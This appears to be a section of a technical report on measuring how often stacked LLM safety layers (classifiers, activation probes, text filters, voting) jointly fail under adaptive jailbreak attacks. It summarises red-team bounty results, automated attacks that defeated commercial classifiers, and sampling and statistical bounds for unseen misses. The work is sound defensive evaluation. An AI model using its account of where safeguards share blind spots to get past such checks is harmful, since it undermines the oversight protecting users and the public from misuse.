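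Adaptive attacks can succeed far more often than fixed ones. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero, and adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. *STACK* (2026) reports that an open-source pipeline of safeguards let through none of a set of catastrophic misuse requests under existing attacks, 71% under an attack built against that pipeline, and 33% under one prepared without access to it. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), which tested current commercial models, fixed attacks succeeded at most 0.2% of the time and adaptive ones far more often.

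### Three measurements of failing together

These results show that miss rates change, but not how the layers' misses overlap afterwards. Alotaibi and Ahmed studied this overlap in August 2026 with seven layers around each of two open models. The main model was Vicuna, which has weak safety training. The other was Meta's Llama 2, which refuses much more readily.

The seven layers were a classifier, two probes at different depths of the model, a filter for text to which the model assigns low probability, a filter for odd-looking text, an added instruction that makes refusal more likely, and a layer that runs several altered copies of the prompt and takes a majority vote. The attacks adapted to whichever layers were in place. Alotaibi and Ahmed used 100 harmful goals and ran each attack three times, for 300 attempts per layer.

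They distinguish three quantities:

| Quantity | What the attacker faces | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap of goals | Each layer alone, with new prompts for each | Whether the same goals are reachable past each layer |
| Overlap on prompts | Two layers that receive the same prompt | How often both layers miss that prompt |
| Assembled stack | All the layers together | How often the attacker gets a harmful answer from the real system |

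The joint miss rate in the earlier formulas is the overlap on prompts. None of these quantities determines the others. If each layer fails on a different wording of the same goal, the overlap of goals can be total while the overlap on prompts is zero. The two are easy to confuse. Alotaibi and Ahmed say that an earlier version of their study measured the overlap of goals but described the layers as failing on the same inputs.

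### How much two attacks agree without any safeguards

Some goals are easier than others to obtain from a given model, so two attacks may succeed on the same goals for reasons unrelated to the layers. To measure this overlap, Alotaibi and Ahmed ran their first attack repeatedly on Vicuna with no safeguard in place. The three pairs of runs had correlations of φ = 0.66, 0.64 and 0.56, with an average of 0.62.

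They then compared which goals the attack achieved past each layer. For the 15 pairs that didn't include the classifier, φ ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. Five pairs were above 0.62, but by no more than 0.026, which is much less than the differences between the three control values. The experiment therefore found no pair of layers that failed on the same goals more often than the unprotected model did in two separate runs.

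The layers were still far from independent, with an average φ of 0.585 across those 15 pairs. The adjustment for difficulty described earlier lowered it by 71%, to 0.171. A second method, which fitted a single difficulty to each goal, attributed 83% of the correlation to difficulty. The cause makes little immediate difference to someone estimating risk, because a φ of 0.6 raises the joint miss rate by the same amount whether it comes from difficult goals or similar layers. It matters more to someone choosing layers, because replacing one layer with a less similar one may not help if the correlation comes from the goals.

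The overlap on prompts was even easier to misread. Alotaibi and Ahmed gave every layer the same 800 prompts from their searches. The filter for improbable text and one of the probes blocked none of them, so both always returned the unprotected model's own answer. That gave them a φ of exactly 1, which could be mistaken for a completely shared blind spot. Two other layers returned the unprotected model's answer on at least 770 of the 800 prompts. On Llama 2, one probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts (64%) but gave hardly any protection, because most of the prompts it blocked would have failed anyway. The prompts that produced harmful answers were almost the same with and without it (φ = 0.965).

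### What the assembled stacks let through

The classifier stopped almost every attempt in the first attack, which left too few harmful answers to compare the predictions. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore also attacked the other six layers stacked together, as well as four pairs of layers. The table shows the share of attempts that produced a harmful answer from Vicuna, next to three predictions based on tests of each layer alone. The independence column multiplies the layers' separate rates. The overlap column counts the goals for which the attack got past every layer when the layers were tested separately.

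| Stack | Independence | Overlap of separate tests | Measured | Best single layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six layers | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Improbable-text and odd-text filters | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Two probes | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Probe and added instruction | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Odd-text filter and voting layer | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.65 |

For the six-layer stack, worst-case dependence predicted a rate about 13% above the measured rate, while independence predicted a quarter of the measured rate. All four pairs had rates equal to or slightly above that of their best layer. A pair can exceed its best layer's rate, which would otherwise be a maximum, because the rates come from separate searches and each, with 300 attempts, has a margin of error of about five percentage points.

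The overlap of separate tests gave too low an estimate in every row. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute this to interactions between layers, but chance in the search would also produce it. Two runs against the unprotected model each succeed on 74% of goals, but with a φ of 0.62, both succeed on only 67%. Counting only the goals on which both runs succeed therefore lowers the rate by seven points through chance alone, and this drop can be mistaken for protection. It is about the size of the gap for each pair. The effect grows with the number of runs. If the goals' success rates follow a Beta distribution with the same average and correlation, six unprotected runs would all succeed on only about 56% of goals.

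The independence figure of 0.14 also counts the model's own refusals six times. Counting them once raises the prediction to about 0.64, close to the best single layer's 0.65. The two predictions nearly coincide because five of the six layers had almost no effect on the first attack. With any one of these five in place, the attack succeeded 72% to 75% of the time, compared with 74% without safeguards. The experiment shows that worst-case dependence is about right when most layers do almost nothing, but it's weak evidence about stacks with several effective layers.

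On Llama 2, the six-layer stack gave a harmful answer in 19 of 300 attempts. Its best single layer did so in 16, while the overlap of separate tests predicted 4. The best layer's rate was again a close estimate of the stack's, though slightly too low.

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, had found something similar with image classifiers. An attacker who knew the defences had to alter an image hardly more to fool three detectors at once than to fool the strongest one. Images altered to fool one defence also often fooled others, which the paper suggested as a reason why combining defences helps so little. The first attack's prompts also transferred between layers on Vicuna. With the classifier left out, they worked on 72% of goals against the layer they were written for and on 70% against other layers.

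Assuming worst-case dependence therefore gave a close estimate in these tests, but only because Alotaibi and Ahmed measured each layer's miss rate under the same attack they used on the stack.

### The same layers under a different attack

The next table shows how often Vicuna gave a harmful answer with each layer in place, for four kinds of prompt. Plain prompts state the goal. The fixed attack adds the same text to every prompt, while the first and second attacks search for a new prompt for each goal.

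| Layer | Plain | Fixed attack | First attack | Second attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 0.07 | 0.32 | 0.74 | 0.22 |
| Improbable-text filter | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| Odd-text filter | 0.07 | 0.32 | 0.74 | 0.24 |
| Probe, middle of model | 0.03 | 0.29 | 0.73 | 0.21 |
| Probe, early in model | 0.03 | 0.32 | 0.75 | 0.21 |
| Added instruction | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.75 | 0.07 |
| Voting layer | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.19 |
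| Classifier | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.19 |

On plain prompts, the best of the six layers other than the classifier missed 3%, so an analyst who tested with those prompts would take 3% as the worst case for the stack. The first attack got past all six layers 57% of the time, 19 times as often. Testing with the fixed attack is even more misleading. The filter for improbable text blocked all 100 of those prompts, which would put the worst case at zero, but at the same setting it blocked none of the 100 prompts from the first attack. The probe in the middle of the model blocked 89 of the 100 plain prompts and none from the first attack.

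The first adaptive attack got past the classifier 3% of the time, but the second did so 19% of the time. Testing under one strong adaptive attack therefore doesn't make 3% a safe figure to use. The second attack tried a median of only 24 candidate prompts per goal, compared with 720 for the first. Every other layer did better against the second attack, as one would expect from the smaller search.

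The two attacks also succeeded on mostly different goals. Of the 300 attempts on the classifier, 3 succeeded with both attacks, 6 only with the first and 55 only with the second, so an attacker who could use either would have succeeded in 64, or about 21%. The second attack failed in 81% of attempts on the classifier, but the classifier may have contributed less than this suggests, because the same attack failed in 78% of attempts on the unprotected model. This comparison somewhat understates the classifier's effect, because attacks on protected models started from prompts that had already worked on the unprotected one and then searched further.

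A stack made of the classifier and the filter for improbable text would have a worst-case miss rate of 3% under the first attack and 19% under the second. An analyst who had tested only with the first attack and assumed worst-case dependence would underestimate the second rate by a factor of about six. Assuming more overlap could not correct this, because worst-case dependence already assumes total overlap.

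*Reflex-Guard* (2026) reports an even sharper contrast. At a single threshold, another classifier caught all 60 prompts from one kind of attack and none of the 60 from another. A much lower threshold caught all 120, but lowering a threshold generally blocks more harmless requests too.

More searching can also raise an attack's success rate against a model with no safeguards. The first attack succeeded on 15% of goals against unprotected Llama 2. In one run, Alotaibi and Ahmed gave the unprotected model the prompts that the attack had found while facing the voting layer, and the model produced harmful answers for 42% of goals. So 15% was a poor estimate of what this kind of attack could achieve. With the voting layer in place, the same prompts worked on 53% of goals. The difference between 42% and 53% could be chance, but if it is real, the layer helped the attacker. The bound on goals wouldn't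 apply in that case, because it assumes that layers only allow or block.

### What the study leaves open about strong layers

Both models date from 2023 and have only about 7 billion parameters. The attacks used single prompts, not conversations, and the goals came from one public collection. Alotaibi and Ahmed say their study does not establish that leading models or companies' private stacks have the same structure. Few companies would accept the layers as configured, since all seven together refused 83% of one set of harmless prompts.

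The most serious gap concerns strong layers, because correlation is undefined for a layer that never misses and unreliable for one that rarely misses. Alotaibi and Ahmed chose Vicuna as their main model because its layers would fail often enough to compare.

The classifier's low φ with the other layers, 0.01 to 0.11, doesn't show that it is nearly independent of them. The classifier missed 3% of attempts and the improbable-text filter missed 72%. At those miss rates φ can't exceed about 0.11, so the 0.11 between these two layers is about as high as it could be. Both would fail on 2.2% of attempts under independence and on 3% under total overlap, a difference of fewer than three attempts in 300, which is too small to tell the two assumptions apart with data like these. Under the first attack, 7 of 300 attempts got a harmful answer with all seven layers in place, compared with 9 with the classifier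 alone.

On Llama 2, the seven-layer stack gave none in 300 attempts. Srivastava gives the usual formula for such results, in which n trials without a failure put the 95% upper limit on the failure rate at:

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 300 trials, the upper limit is about 1%. But the formula requires independent trials drawn from the conditions in which people will use the system. The 300 attempts were three runs on the same 100 goals, and 100 independent trials would give an upper limit of 3%. Neither figure applies to an attacker who uses a different attack from the first.

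The choice of assumption matters most for layers with low miss rates. These measurements don't show how much the misses of two such layers overlap under attack, so it is safer to assume total overlap.

### Setting a limit when attackers choose the attack

Littlewood and Strigini suggest averaging separate worst cases, as described earlier for populations, over types of attack. The average stays valid only while the shares of the types do. Attackers who know which type works best can use it every time, so the cautious figure is the highest of the separate worst cases, not their average:

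limit = highest, over attack types, of the best layer's miss rate

Of the seven layers on Vicuna, the classifier had the lowest miss rate against the first attack, at 3%, and the added instruction had the lowest against the second, at 7%. The limit is therefore about 7% for either attack alone, and about 10% (the sum of the two) for an attacker who tries both on every goal. Taking each layer's highest rate first and then choosing the best layer would give 19%, because that method ignores the instruction's strength against the second attack. An attacker could still exceed 10%, because that figure covers only the two attacks in the table, and a third might get past both the classifier and the instruction.

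In *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, Brown and Cox (2011) explain why a defender can't safely replace this maximum with a best guess about what attackers will do. In their example, terrorists can choose between plan A, with a 30% chance of success, and plan B, with a 60% chance. A defender using an ordinary risk assessment would predict B and spend the whole budget defending against it. But if the terrorists can find out in advance whether B would work, there is a 40% chance that they will switch to A. Defending only against B then saves an expected 540,000 lives, while splitting the budget saves 576,000.

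Brown and Cox recommend listing all the attack probabilities consistent with what the defender knows, then choosing the defence with the smallest worst-case expected loss. If the defender can't rule out any mix of attack types, their method gives the limit above. A committee of the US National Academies likewise advised the Department of Homeland Security to model terrorists as intelligent adversaries.

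Another approach is to add a safety margin to a rate measured on ordinary requests. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, proves a result of this kind for a safeguard that checks an AI agent's actions. Suppose tests on ordinary harmful actions guarantee that the chance of letting at least one through during a task is at most δ. The task has H actions, and an attacker who can alter what the safeguard reads by a limited amount can raise its miss rate on each action by at most η. Then:

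chance of at least one miss ≤ δ + Hη

With ten actions and a δ of 5%, the miss rate on each action must be at most 0.5%. If an attacker can increase that rate by some amount η, the limit rises too, from 5% to 25% when η is two percentage points. A developer can restore the 5% limit by aiming for a miss rate of 0.5% minus η on each action, but only if η is below half a percentage point. This also requires an upper bound on η, and Ray notes that attacks found in testing give only a lower bound. For comparison, the classifier's rate on Vicuna differed by 16 percentage points between the first attack and the second.

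A developer who can't establish η can still report how much work an attack takes. Gashi, Povyakalo and Strigini (2016), in *Diversity, Safety and Security in Embedded Systems*, use adversary effort as the counterpart of time to failure, and express the chance of a successful attack as a function of the number of attempts. They study a machine whose control signals travel over three encrypted channels. Giving each channel its own key can greatly increase the effort an attacker needs, but does not make up for a serious weakness in the encryption. Similarly, adding safeguards does not make up for a single wording that gets past all of them.

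For a stack, the equivalent would be a separate curve for each attack, showing the share of goals reached after 10, 100 or 1,000 candidate prompts. The second attack reached more goals against the classifier with 24 candidates than the first did with 720, so a curve for the first alone would make the classifier look much harder to beat than it is. The curves also go out of date. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) points out that attackers keep learning about a safeguard with each attempt, while the safeguard typically stays the same.

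## What production traffic and red-team tests can each measure

A company can replace some of these assumptions with data from two sources. Its production traffic, the requests that real users send, contains all three threat populations in their true proportions, but nobody has labelled the harmful requests. Red-team tests, in which people attack the service on the company's behalf, consist of known attacks, but their number depends on how many testers the company hires. Srivastava splits the risk from misuse into the chance that someone attempts it and the chance that the attempt succeeds against the controls. Production traffic is better for estimating the chance of an attempt, and red-team tests are better for estimating the chance of success.

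### What the logs leave out

The month-long trial of Anthropic's probe-and-classifier cascade illustrates how little one can learn about misses from a log. Cunningham and colleagues ran the system in shadow from 1 December 2025, judging real queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without acting on the verdicts. Out of every million queries, the system flagged 500 and passed about 945,000 on the probe's verdict alone.

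These figures are not enough to calculate a miss rate, because the 500 flagged queries include an unknown number of false alarms and the 999,500 others include an unknown number of harmful queries. Suppose 100 of the flagged queries were harmful. The log would look the same whether the system let through one other harmful query, for a miss rate of about 1%, or another 100, for a miss rate of 50%.

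A log can also lack flags because a layer never ran. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons did not run on any traffic from its human feedback platforms, which about 50,000 people used. An analyst who saw no flags in that traffic could have wrongly concluded that the requests were harmless. A useful log therefore records which layers ran on each request and what they decided.

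The log also needs to record what the user received. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, when a classifier flags a request to Fable 5, the service passes it to Opus 5, a model with less biological capability, so the user may still get an answer. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier test in which a software error let testers receive up to 128 tokens (words or parts of words) after a classifier had flagged the answer. A log of verdicts alone would have counted those answers as caught.

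### How a layer's position biases its record

When layers run in sequence, a later layer checks only part of the traffic, and its measured miss rate depends on which part. Suppose a service receives 1,000 harmful requests and Layer A misses 100 of them. Layer B would miss 60 of those 100, and 90 of the 900 that A catches.

| What B sees | B's measured miss rate |
|---|---|
| Only requests that A flags, as in a cascade | 90 of 900 (10%) |
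| Every request | 150 of 1,000 (15%) |
| Only requests that A allows, as when A blocks first | 60 of 100 (60%) |

The true joint miss rate is 6%. An analyst with data from the cascade would multiply A's 10% by B's 10% and get 1%, because the cascade never tests B on the requests that A misses. This error matters if the company wants to estimate the gain from running B on every request and letting either layer block. It doesn't affect the cascade's own miss rate, which is 19% (A's 100 misses plus B's 90).

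When A blocks first, the 60% is exactly the figure the analyst needs, since 10% × 60% = 6%. But to measure it, the analyst would have to find the harmful requests among everything A allowed. The figure also doesn't show that B is a poor layer in general.

Running every layer on a random sample of traffic removes this bias. Each layer records a verdict on every sampled request, even if another layer has already blocked or allowed it. If a layer reads the model's answers, the model must also answer the blocked requests in the sample, and the company keeps those answers private.

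### Auditing a random sample

Even when every verdict is recorded, reviewers still have to find the harmful requests that no layer flagged, and these are rare. If one request in 10,000 is harmful and the stack misses 2% of those, there will be about one joint miss per 500,000 requests, and reviewers would have to read about 25 million requests to find 50.

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) makes the same point about tests of models. The number of labelled samples needed to estimate a failure rate to a given relative precision is inversely proportional to that rate. Two thousand samples typically contain no failures, which is not enough to estimate the rate, and two models with no observed failures may still have very different failure rates.

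Light sampling makes the problem worse. The blog ai.rud.is (2026) lists how much of Anthropic's internal traffic the company's offline monitors read, which ranges from everything in one category to 0.02% in another. If 100 harmful exchanges occurred in traffic sampled at 0.02%, the chance that a monitor would read any of them is about 2%. A second automatic stage filters out likely false alarms, and people then review about 50 cases a week. These reviews can measure how often the monitors are wrong when they flag something, but not how often they miss something.

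To measure misses, reviewers need to read requests that no layer flagged. These should be mixed with flagged requests and the verdicts hidden, because a reviewer who knows that every layer allowed a request may be inclined to agree. A second reviewer should check every apparent miss, because false alarms can far outnumber real misses. In the example above, 100 of a million requests are harmful and the stack misses 2. A reviewer who wrongly marked 0.1% of harmless requests as harmful would report about 1,000 false misses alongside those 2.

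Sampling doubtful requests at a higher rate saves effort, as long as the analyst weights the results by the sampling rates. Suppose 990,000 requests pass without being flagged by any layer. Of these, 90,000 received a middling score from at least one layer, and 900,000 received low scores from all of them. Reviewers read 9,000 from each group and find 4 harmful requests in the first and none in the second. They read a tenth of the first group, so it probably contains about 40 misses. The second could still contain up to 300, at 95% confidence. Most of the uncertainty therefore comes from requests that every layer confidently allowed, which is where harmful requests would end up if the layers shared a blind spot.

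### Estimating unseen misses from shared catches

Ecologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same method can estimate how many harmful requests two layers both missed.

Suppose both layers run on all the traffic, and reviewers confirm that layer A caught 900 harmful requests, layer B caught 800, and 720 of these were the same requests. B therefore caught 80% of what A caught. If B also caught 80% of all the harmful requests, its 800 catches imply a total of 1,000. At least one layer caught 900 + 800 − 720 = 980, so both missed 20:

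missed by both = (caught only by A × caught only by B) / caught by both = (180 × 80) / 720 = 20

The calculation gives a joint miss rate of 2%, the product of A's miss rate (10%) and B's (20%), because it assumes that B does as well on the requests A missed as on those A caught. This is the independence assumption, so the calculation would give 2% however much the misses really overlap, and it can't be used to test independence.

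The size of the error depends on the odds ratio, which is the odds that B misses a request A missed, divided by the odds that B misses a request A caught. The number of requests both miss is 20 times this ratio. For Haiku and Opus, Yang's counts give a ratio of about 15.

| Odds ratio | Missed by both | All harmful requests | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (independent) | 20 | 1,000 | 2% |
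| 5 | 100 | 1,080 | 9.3% |
| 15 | 300 | 1,280 | 23% |

All three rows fit the same observed catches. When the layers' misses are positively coupled, as they usually are, 20 is a lower limit. The method can therefore show that a stack is worse than claimed, but not that it is good enough. Pooling accidental sources with determined attackers creates coupling, so applying the method to each population separately should reduce the error.

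False alarms also distort the estimate. If 90 of the 180 requests that only A caught were harmless, removing them would cut the estimate from 20 misses to 10. A third layer lets an analyst estimate the coupling between pairs of layers, but only by assuming that the three have no further coupling as a group.

An audit can test the estimate. Suppose 10 million requests passed both layers unflagged. If 300 of them were harmful, the rate would be 30 per million. To rule out a rate that high at 95% confidence, reviewers would have to read about 100,000 of these requests and find no harmful ones.

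A company can also look for misses after the fact. Since May 2025, Anthropic has used more powerful classifiers offline to look for jailbreaks. Its *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes misuse that its investigators disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Any of these cases in which the live layers allowed the requests is a confirmed joint miss. Counting these misses gives another lower limit, because the count leaves out any misuse that the investigators also missed.

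### What red-team results measure

Red-team testers know their requests are harmful, which avoids the labelling problem. Cunningham and colleagues offered testers up to $35,000 for attacks that made Claude answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of the questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The table compares four systems they tested.

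| System | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Production refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Cascade of probe and classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the last system, and the one successful attack took 30 hours to find. This system had the lowest rate of discoveries per query, but a single discovery is weak evidence for a ranking. At the discovery rate of the system in the first row, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with a 12% chance of finding one or none.

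The testers who found one vulnerability in 198,000 queries learned from earlier attempts as they searched, so the result doesn't mean that an attacker's next query has a 1 in 198,000 chance of success. Once someone finds a working attack, it succeeds on most of the questions until the company fixes the weakness. The rate also depends on how testers work, since a person who sends thousands of small variations raises the query count without making the system safer.

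A vulnerability also differs from a miss. An attack that obtained answers to five of the eight questions would not count as a vulnerability, even though the layers had missed all five. When Cunningham and colleagues replayed about 7,000 recorded red-team exchanges, their best probe on its own let through about 1.4% of the attacks, which is thousands of times higher than the rate of vulnerabilities per query.

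Results also change with the testers' methods. In Cunningham and colleagues' bounty programme, nobody found an attack on the two-classifier cascade that produced answers to all eight questions about as detailed as an unprotected model's. Experts outside the programme found such attacks with substantial effort and automated tools. In February 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute announced that an automated method had defeated Anthropic's classifiers, against which human red-teamers had found only one fully successful attack in more than 3,700 hours.

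Government and independent testers therefore often report effort or cost. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, found that breaking the models with the strongest safeguards took longer and required more sophisticated attacks, with a 40-fold difference for some kinds of request. Computer Weekly reported that the time the institute's testers needed to find a working attack generally rose from minutes to several hours over successive models, though they could get past the safeguards of every system they tested.

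*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, by the research organisation FAR.AI (July 2026), estimates what an attacker would have to spend to break four models reliably. It reports that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held. These results help a company compare products, but they don't give the share of attacks that succeed, because nobody knows how many attackers would spend $300 or several hours.

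Success rates for particular attacks have the opposite limitation. In *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, Poireault (2026) reports that a new classifier blocks one known technique in more than 99% of cases, but an attacker can choose a different technique. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, published in September, reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. This result describes the worst attack found so far, not how often the layers miss. Outside tests can also be harder to obtain. In *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, Kelly (2026) reports that the institute did not test that model before its release, the first time Anthropic had left it out.

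### Why the results don't combine into one rate

The main figures for Anthropic's probe-and-classifier system describe different events. The 0.05% is a share of all production queries, most of them presumably harmless. The 5.5% is how often the probe sends a query to the classifier for a second check. The one vulnerability is a successful strategy found by paid experts. Because these events differ, multiplying 0.05% by 1 in 198,000 doesn't give the probability of anything, even though the result, about one in 400 million, looks like a very low risk.

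The lower correlation that Cunningham and colleagues found between the probe's scores and a classifier's measures how similarly the two layers rank about 7,000 red-team exchanges. It doesn't show whether both layers score below their thresholds on the same exchanges. Two layers could rank most attacks differently and still give low scores to the same few.

That probe also read the activations of Sonnet 4, while the production system protects Sonnet 4.5. The production system averages the two scores instead of letting either layer block on its own. Putting this correlation into the formula for φ would therefore give a joint miss rate for a stack that is not in use.

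Someone could measure a joint miss rate from the recorded exchanges by counting how many harmful ones both layers let through at their working thresholds. But that rate would apply only to those attacks, which testers had not aimed at the new probe.

Production traffic and red-team tests can complement each other, as the first two systems in the table show. Cunningham and colleagues set both to flag 0.1% of the same public collection of chats, but in production the first refused 0.073% of queries and the second 0.038%. The lower rate could mean fewer false alarms, more misses or different traffic. The second system also had fewer vulnerabilities per red-team query, which makes it less likely that the extra queries it allowed were misses. This is a reason to prefer the second system, but it is not enough to estimate its miss rate.

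### How many tests a claim needs

Srivastava's formula for tests without a failure also gives the number of tests needed. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 10%, a company needs 29 tests without a miss. It needs 299 for a rate below 1% and 2,995 for a rate below 0.1%, or roughly three divided by the rate. If there is one miss, showing a rate below 1% takes 473 tests instead of 299.

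These are numbers of harmful requests. If one production request in 10,000 is harmful, reviewers would have to check about 3 million requests to find 299 harmful ones, so most companies will need to write test requests as well.

These numbers also depend on the trials being independent, so rewordings of one request count for less than different requests. Testing 100 requests in three wordings each gives 300 tests. If outcomes for the same request have a correlation of 0.6, those tests are worth about 300/(1 + 2 × 0.6) = 136 independent ones. With no misses, they would support an upper limit on the miss rate of about 2.2%, not 1%. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) likewise defines a safeguard's miss rate for attacks drawn independently from a single distribution, a condition that determined attackers don't meet.

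Running the tests is cheap compared with labelling them. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (2026) describes 1.43 million calls to AI models that cost about $944. The study applied 23 rules to each action and counted a hazardous action as missed only if no rule flagged it, so it measured the joint miss rate of all the rules directly. It counted errors by the companies hosting the models as misses. It also counted false alarms jointly, recording each harmless action once if any rule would have stopped it.

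### Bounds from measured joint misses

If a company runs every layer on the same 1,000 harmful requests and 30 get past all the layers, the 95% upper limit on the joint miss rate is about 4%. This estimate needs no dependence assumption because it counts joint misses directly.

Sometimes a company has tested its layers only in pairs, perhaps because different teams ran the tests. Bhardwaj and colleagues explain how to use such data to put an upper limit on the probability that every layer misses a request. Three layers that each miss or catch a request produce eight possible patterns, from "all catch" to "all miss". The method finds the highest probability that "all miss" can have while the probabilities of the eight patterns still agree with the measured rates. This is a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that a computer can solve exactly.

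Suppose three layers each miss 10% of requests, and each pair jointly misses 3%. Given only the single rates, all three could jointly miss up to 10%. The pair rates lower that limit to 3%, because any request that gets past all three layers also gets past each pair. The pair rates also rule out independence, under which each pair would jointly miss only 1% and all three would jointly miss 0.1%.

These figures treat the measured rates as exact. Bhardwaj and colleagues allow for limited samples by replacing each rate with a confidence interval. They applied the method to four AI agents that all succeeded on 53.3% of 717 tasks. The mathematics is the same for four layers that all miss. Using single and pairwise results, they bounded the true rate between 24.6% and 60.9%. Adding results for groups of three raised the lower limit to 41.2% but reduced the upper limit only to 59.6%. The upper limit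 is the one that matters for safeguards. Counting the tasks on which all four agents succeeded gives an upper limit of about 56%, so it is better to test all the layers together whenever possible.

Fitting a standard statistical model of dependence is riskier. In an example from Bhardwaj and colleagues, restated for safeguards, three layers each miss 60% of requests, and any two both miss 46.5%. These figures allow the share missed by all three to be anywhere from 33.0% to 46.5%, but a common model gives a single estimate of 39.2%. In a simulation where the true share was at one end of the range, the model's nominal 95% confidence limits were correct in 36% of runs with 250 trials and in 1% with 2,000, because more data narrowed the limits without moving them towards the true value.

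If a company keeps checking a stack's results and stops when they look good, an ordinary confidence limit will be too optimistic. Bhardwaj and colleagues use a running score that remains valid however often someone checks it. To show that a stack catches more than 99% of harmful requests, the score could start at 1, with each catch multiplying it by 1.01 and each joint miss by 0.01. The company can make its claim at 95% confidence when the score reaches 20. That takes 302 catches in a row, three more than a fixed-size test needs, but each joint miss adds about 463 to the number of catches required.

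Such a certificate stays valid as a statement about the past even if the stack later starts to fail. Srivastava therefore attaches an expiry date to each piece of evidence and requires new tests when a component it depends on changes. For safeguards, a new attack should also prompt new tests.

### What to measure for each population

| Population | From production traffic | From tests | What remains uncertain |
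|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental | Verdicts of all layers on a random sample, with a blind audit of requests that none flagged | Joint misses on varied everyday requests, with 2,995 clean trials for a limit of 0.1% | Whether written requests resemble real accidents |
| Casual | How often people try again after a refusal, with their conversations linked where possible | Share of requests that get past the whole stack at least once in five or ten rewordings | How many people retry on another company's service |
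| Determined | Misuse found after the live layers allowed it, as a lower limit | Hours, cost and attempts before the first success against the whole stack, for each kind of attack, plus each layer's misses on the same prompts | Whether a new attack would do better |

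## Weighting the populations by requests, attempts or harm

A company that wants one risk figure for its service has to add up its estimates for the three populations, and the weights can matter more than the dependence assumption. For a year of use, the sum over the populations is:

expected harm = Σ (sources × tries per source × joint miss rate × harm per success)

The dependence assumption affects only the joint miss rate. The other three factors determine how much each population's joint miss rate counts.

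Layers A and B from the earlier example can each block a request on their own. A misses 2% of accidental requests, 10% of casual ones and 80% of determined ones, while B misses 10%, 5% and 60%. This time, determined attackers are much rarer. In one year, 900,000 accidental sources send one harmful request each, 19,900 casual misusers try five times each, and five determined attackers try 100 times each, for a total of one million harmful requests. Under worst-case dependence, the stack lets through 18,000 requests from accidental sources, 4,975 from casual misusers and 300 from determined attackers. The last column of the table assumes that a determined attacker's success does 1,000 times as much harm as anyone else's.

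| Population | Share of sources | Share of requests | Share of harmful answers | Share of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental | 97.8% | 90% | 77.3% | 5.6% |
| Casual | 2.2% | 9.95% | 21.4% | 1.5% |
| Determined | 0.0005% | 0.05% | 1.3% | 92.9% |

Five attackers account for about one harmful answer in 78 but more than nine tenths of the harm.

### Opposite answers from the same layers

An analyst might reasonably assume independence for accidental sources, whose requests don't adapt to the layers, and worst-case dependence for the other two populations. If every success counts equally, this gives an estimate of 0.0071 successes per harmful request. Assuming worst-case dependence for all three populations gives 0.0233, or 3.3 times as much. The whole difference comes from accidental sources, because the assumption for the other two populations is the same in both estimates.

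That difference stays at 0.0162 however harmful the attackers' successes are, so it matters less as that harm grows. In this table, one unit is the harm from an accidental or casual success.

| Harm from a determined attacker's success | Independence for accidental sources only | Worst case for everybody | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0071 | 0.0233 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 0.0098 | 0.0260 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 0.0368 | 0.0530 | 1.4 |
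| 1,000 | 0.307 | 0.323 | 1.05 |

At 1,000 units, the gap is only 5%. Someone weighting by requests would therefore conclude that a single worst-case rule badly overstates the risk, while someone weighting by harm would conclude that the rule makes almost no difference.

The weights can also change which layer the company should buy if it can afford only one. Of the million requests, A would let through about 28,000 and B about 95,000, so A is much better by request count. But if each success by a determined attacker counts as 1,000 units of harm and every other success as one, A allows about 428,000 units and B about 395,000, because B lets fewer of the determined attackers' requests through. B becomes the better choice when a determined attacker's success does more than about 670 times the harm of an ordinary one.

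### Making the factors match

These totals count each of the determined attackers' 300 harmful answers as a separate success worth 1,000 units. But an attacker may have one goal and need only one answer. Five attackers could then do at most 5,000 units of harm, not 300,000. If the other populations' figures stay the same, assuming the worst case for every population again gives a much higher total, 2.4 times the total from assuming independence for accidental sources. For a source with a single goal, the analyst should replace tries × joint miss rate with the chance of at least one success.

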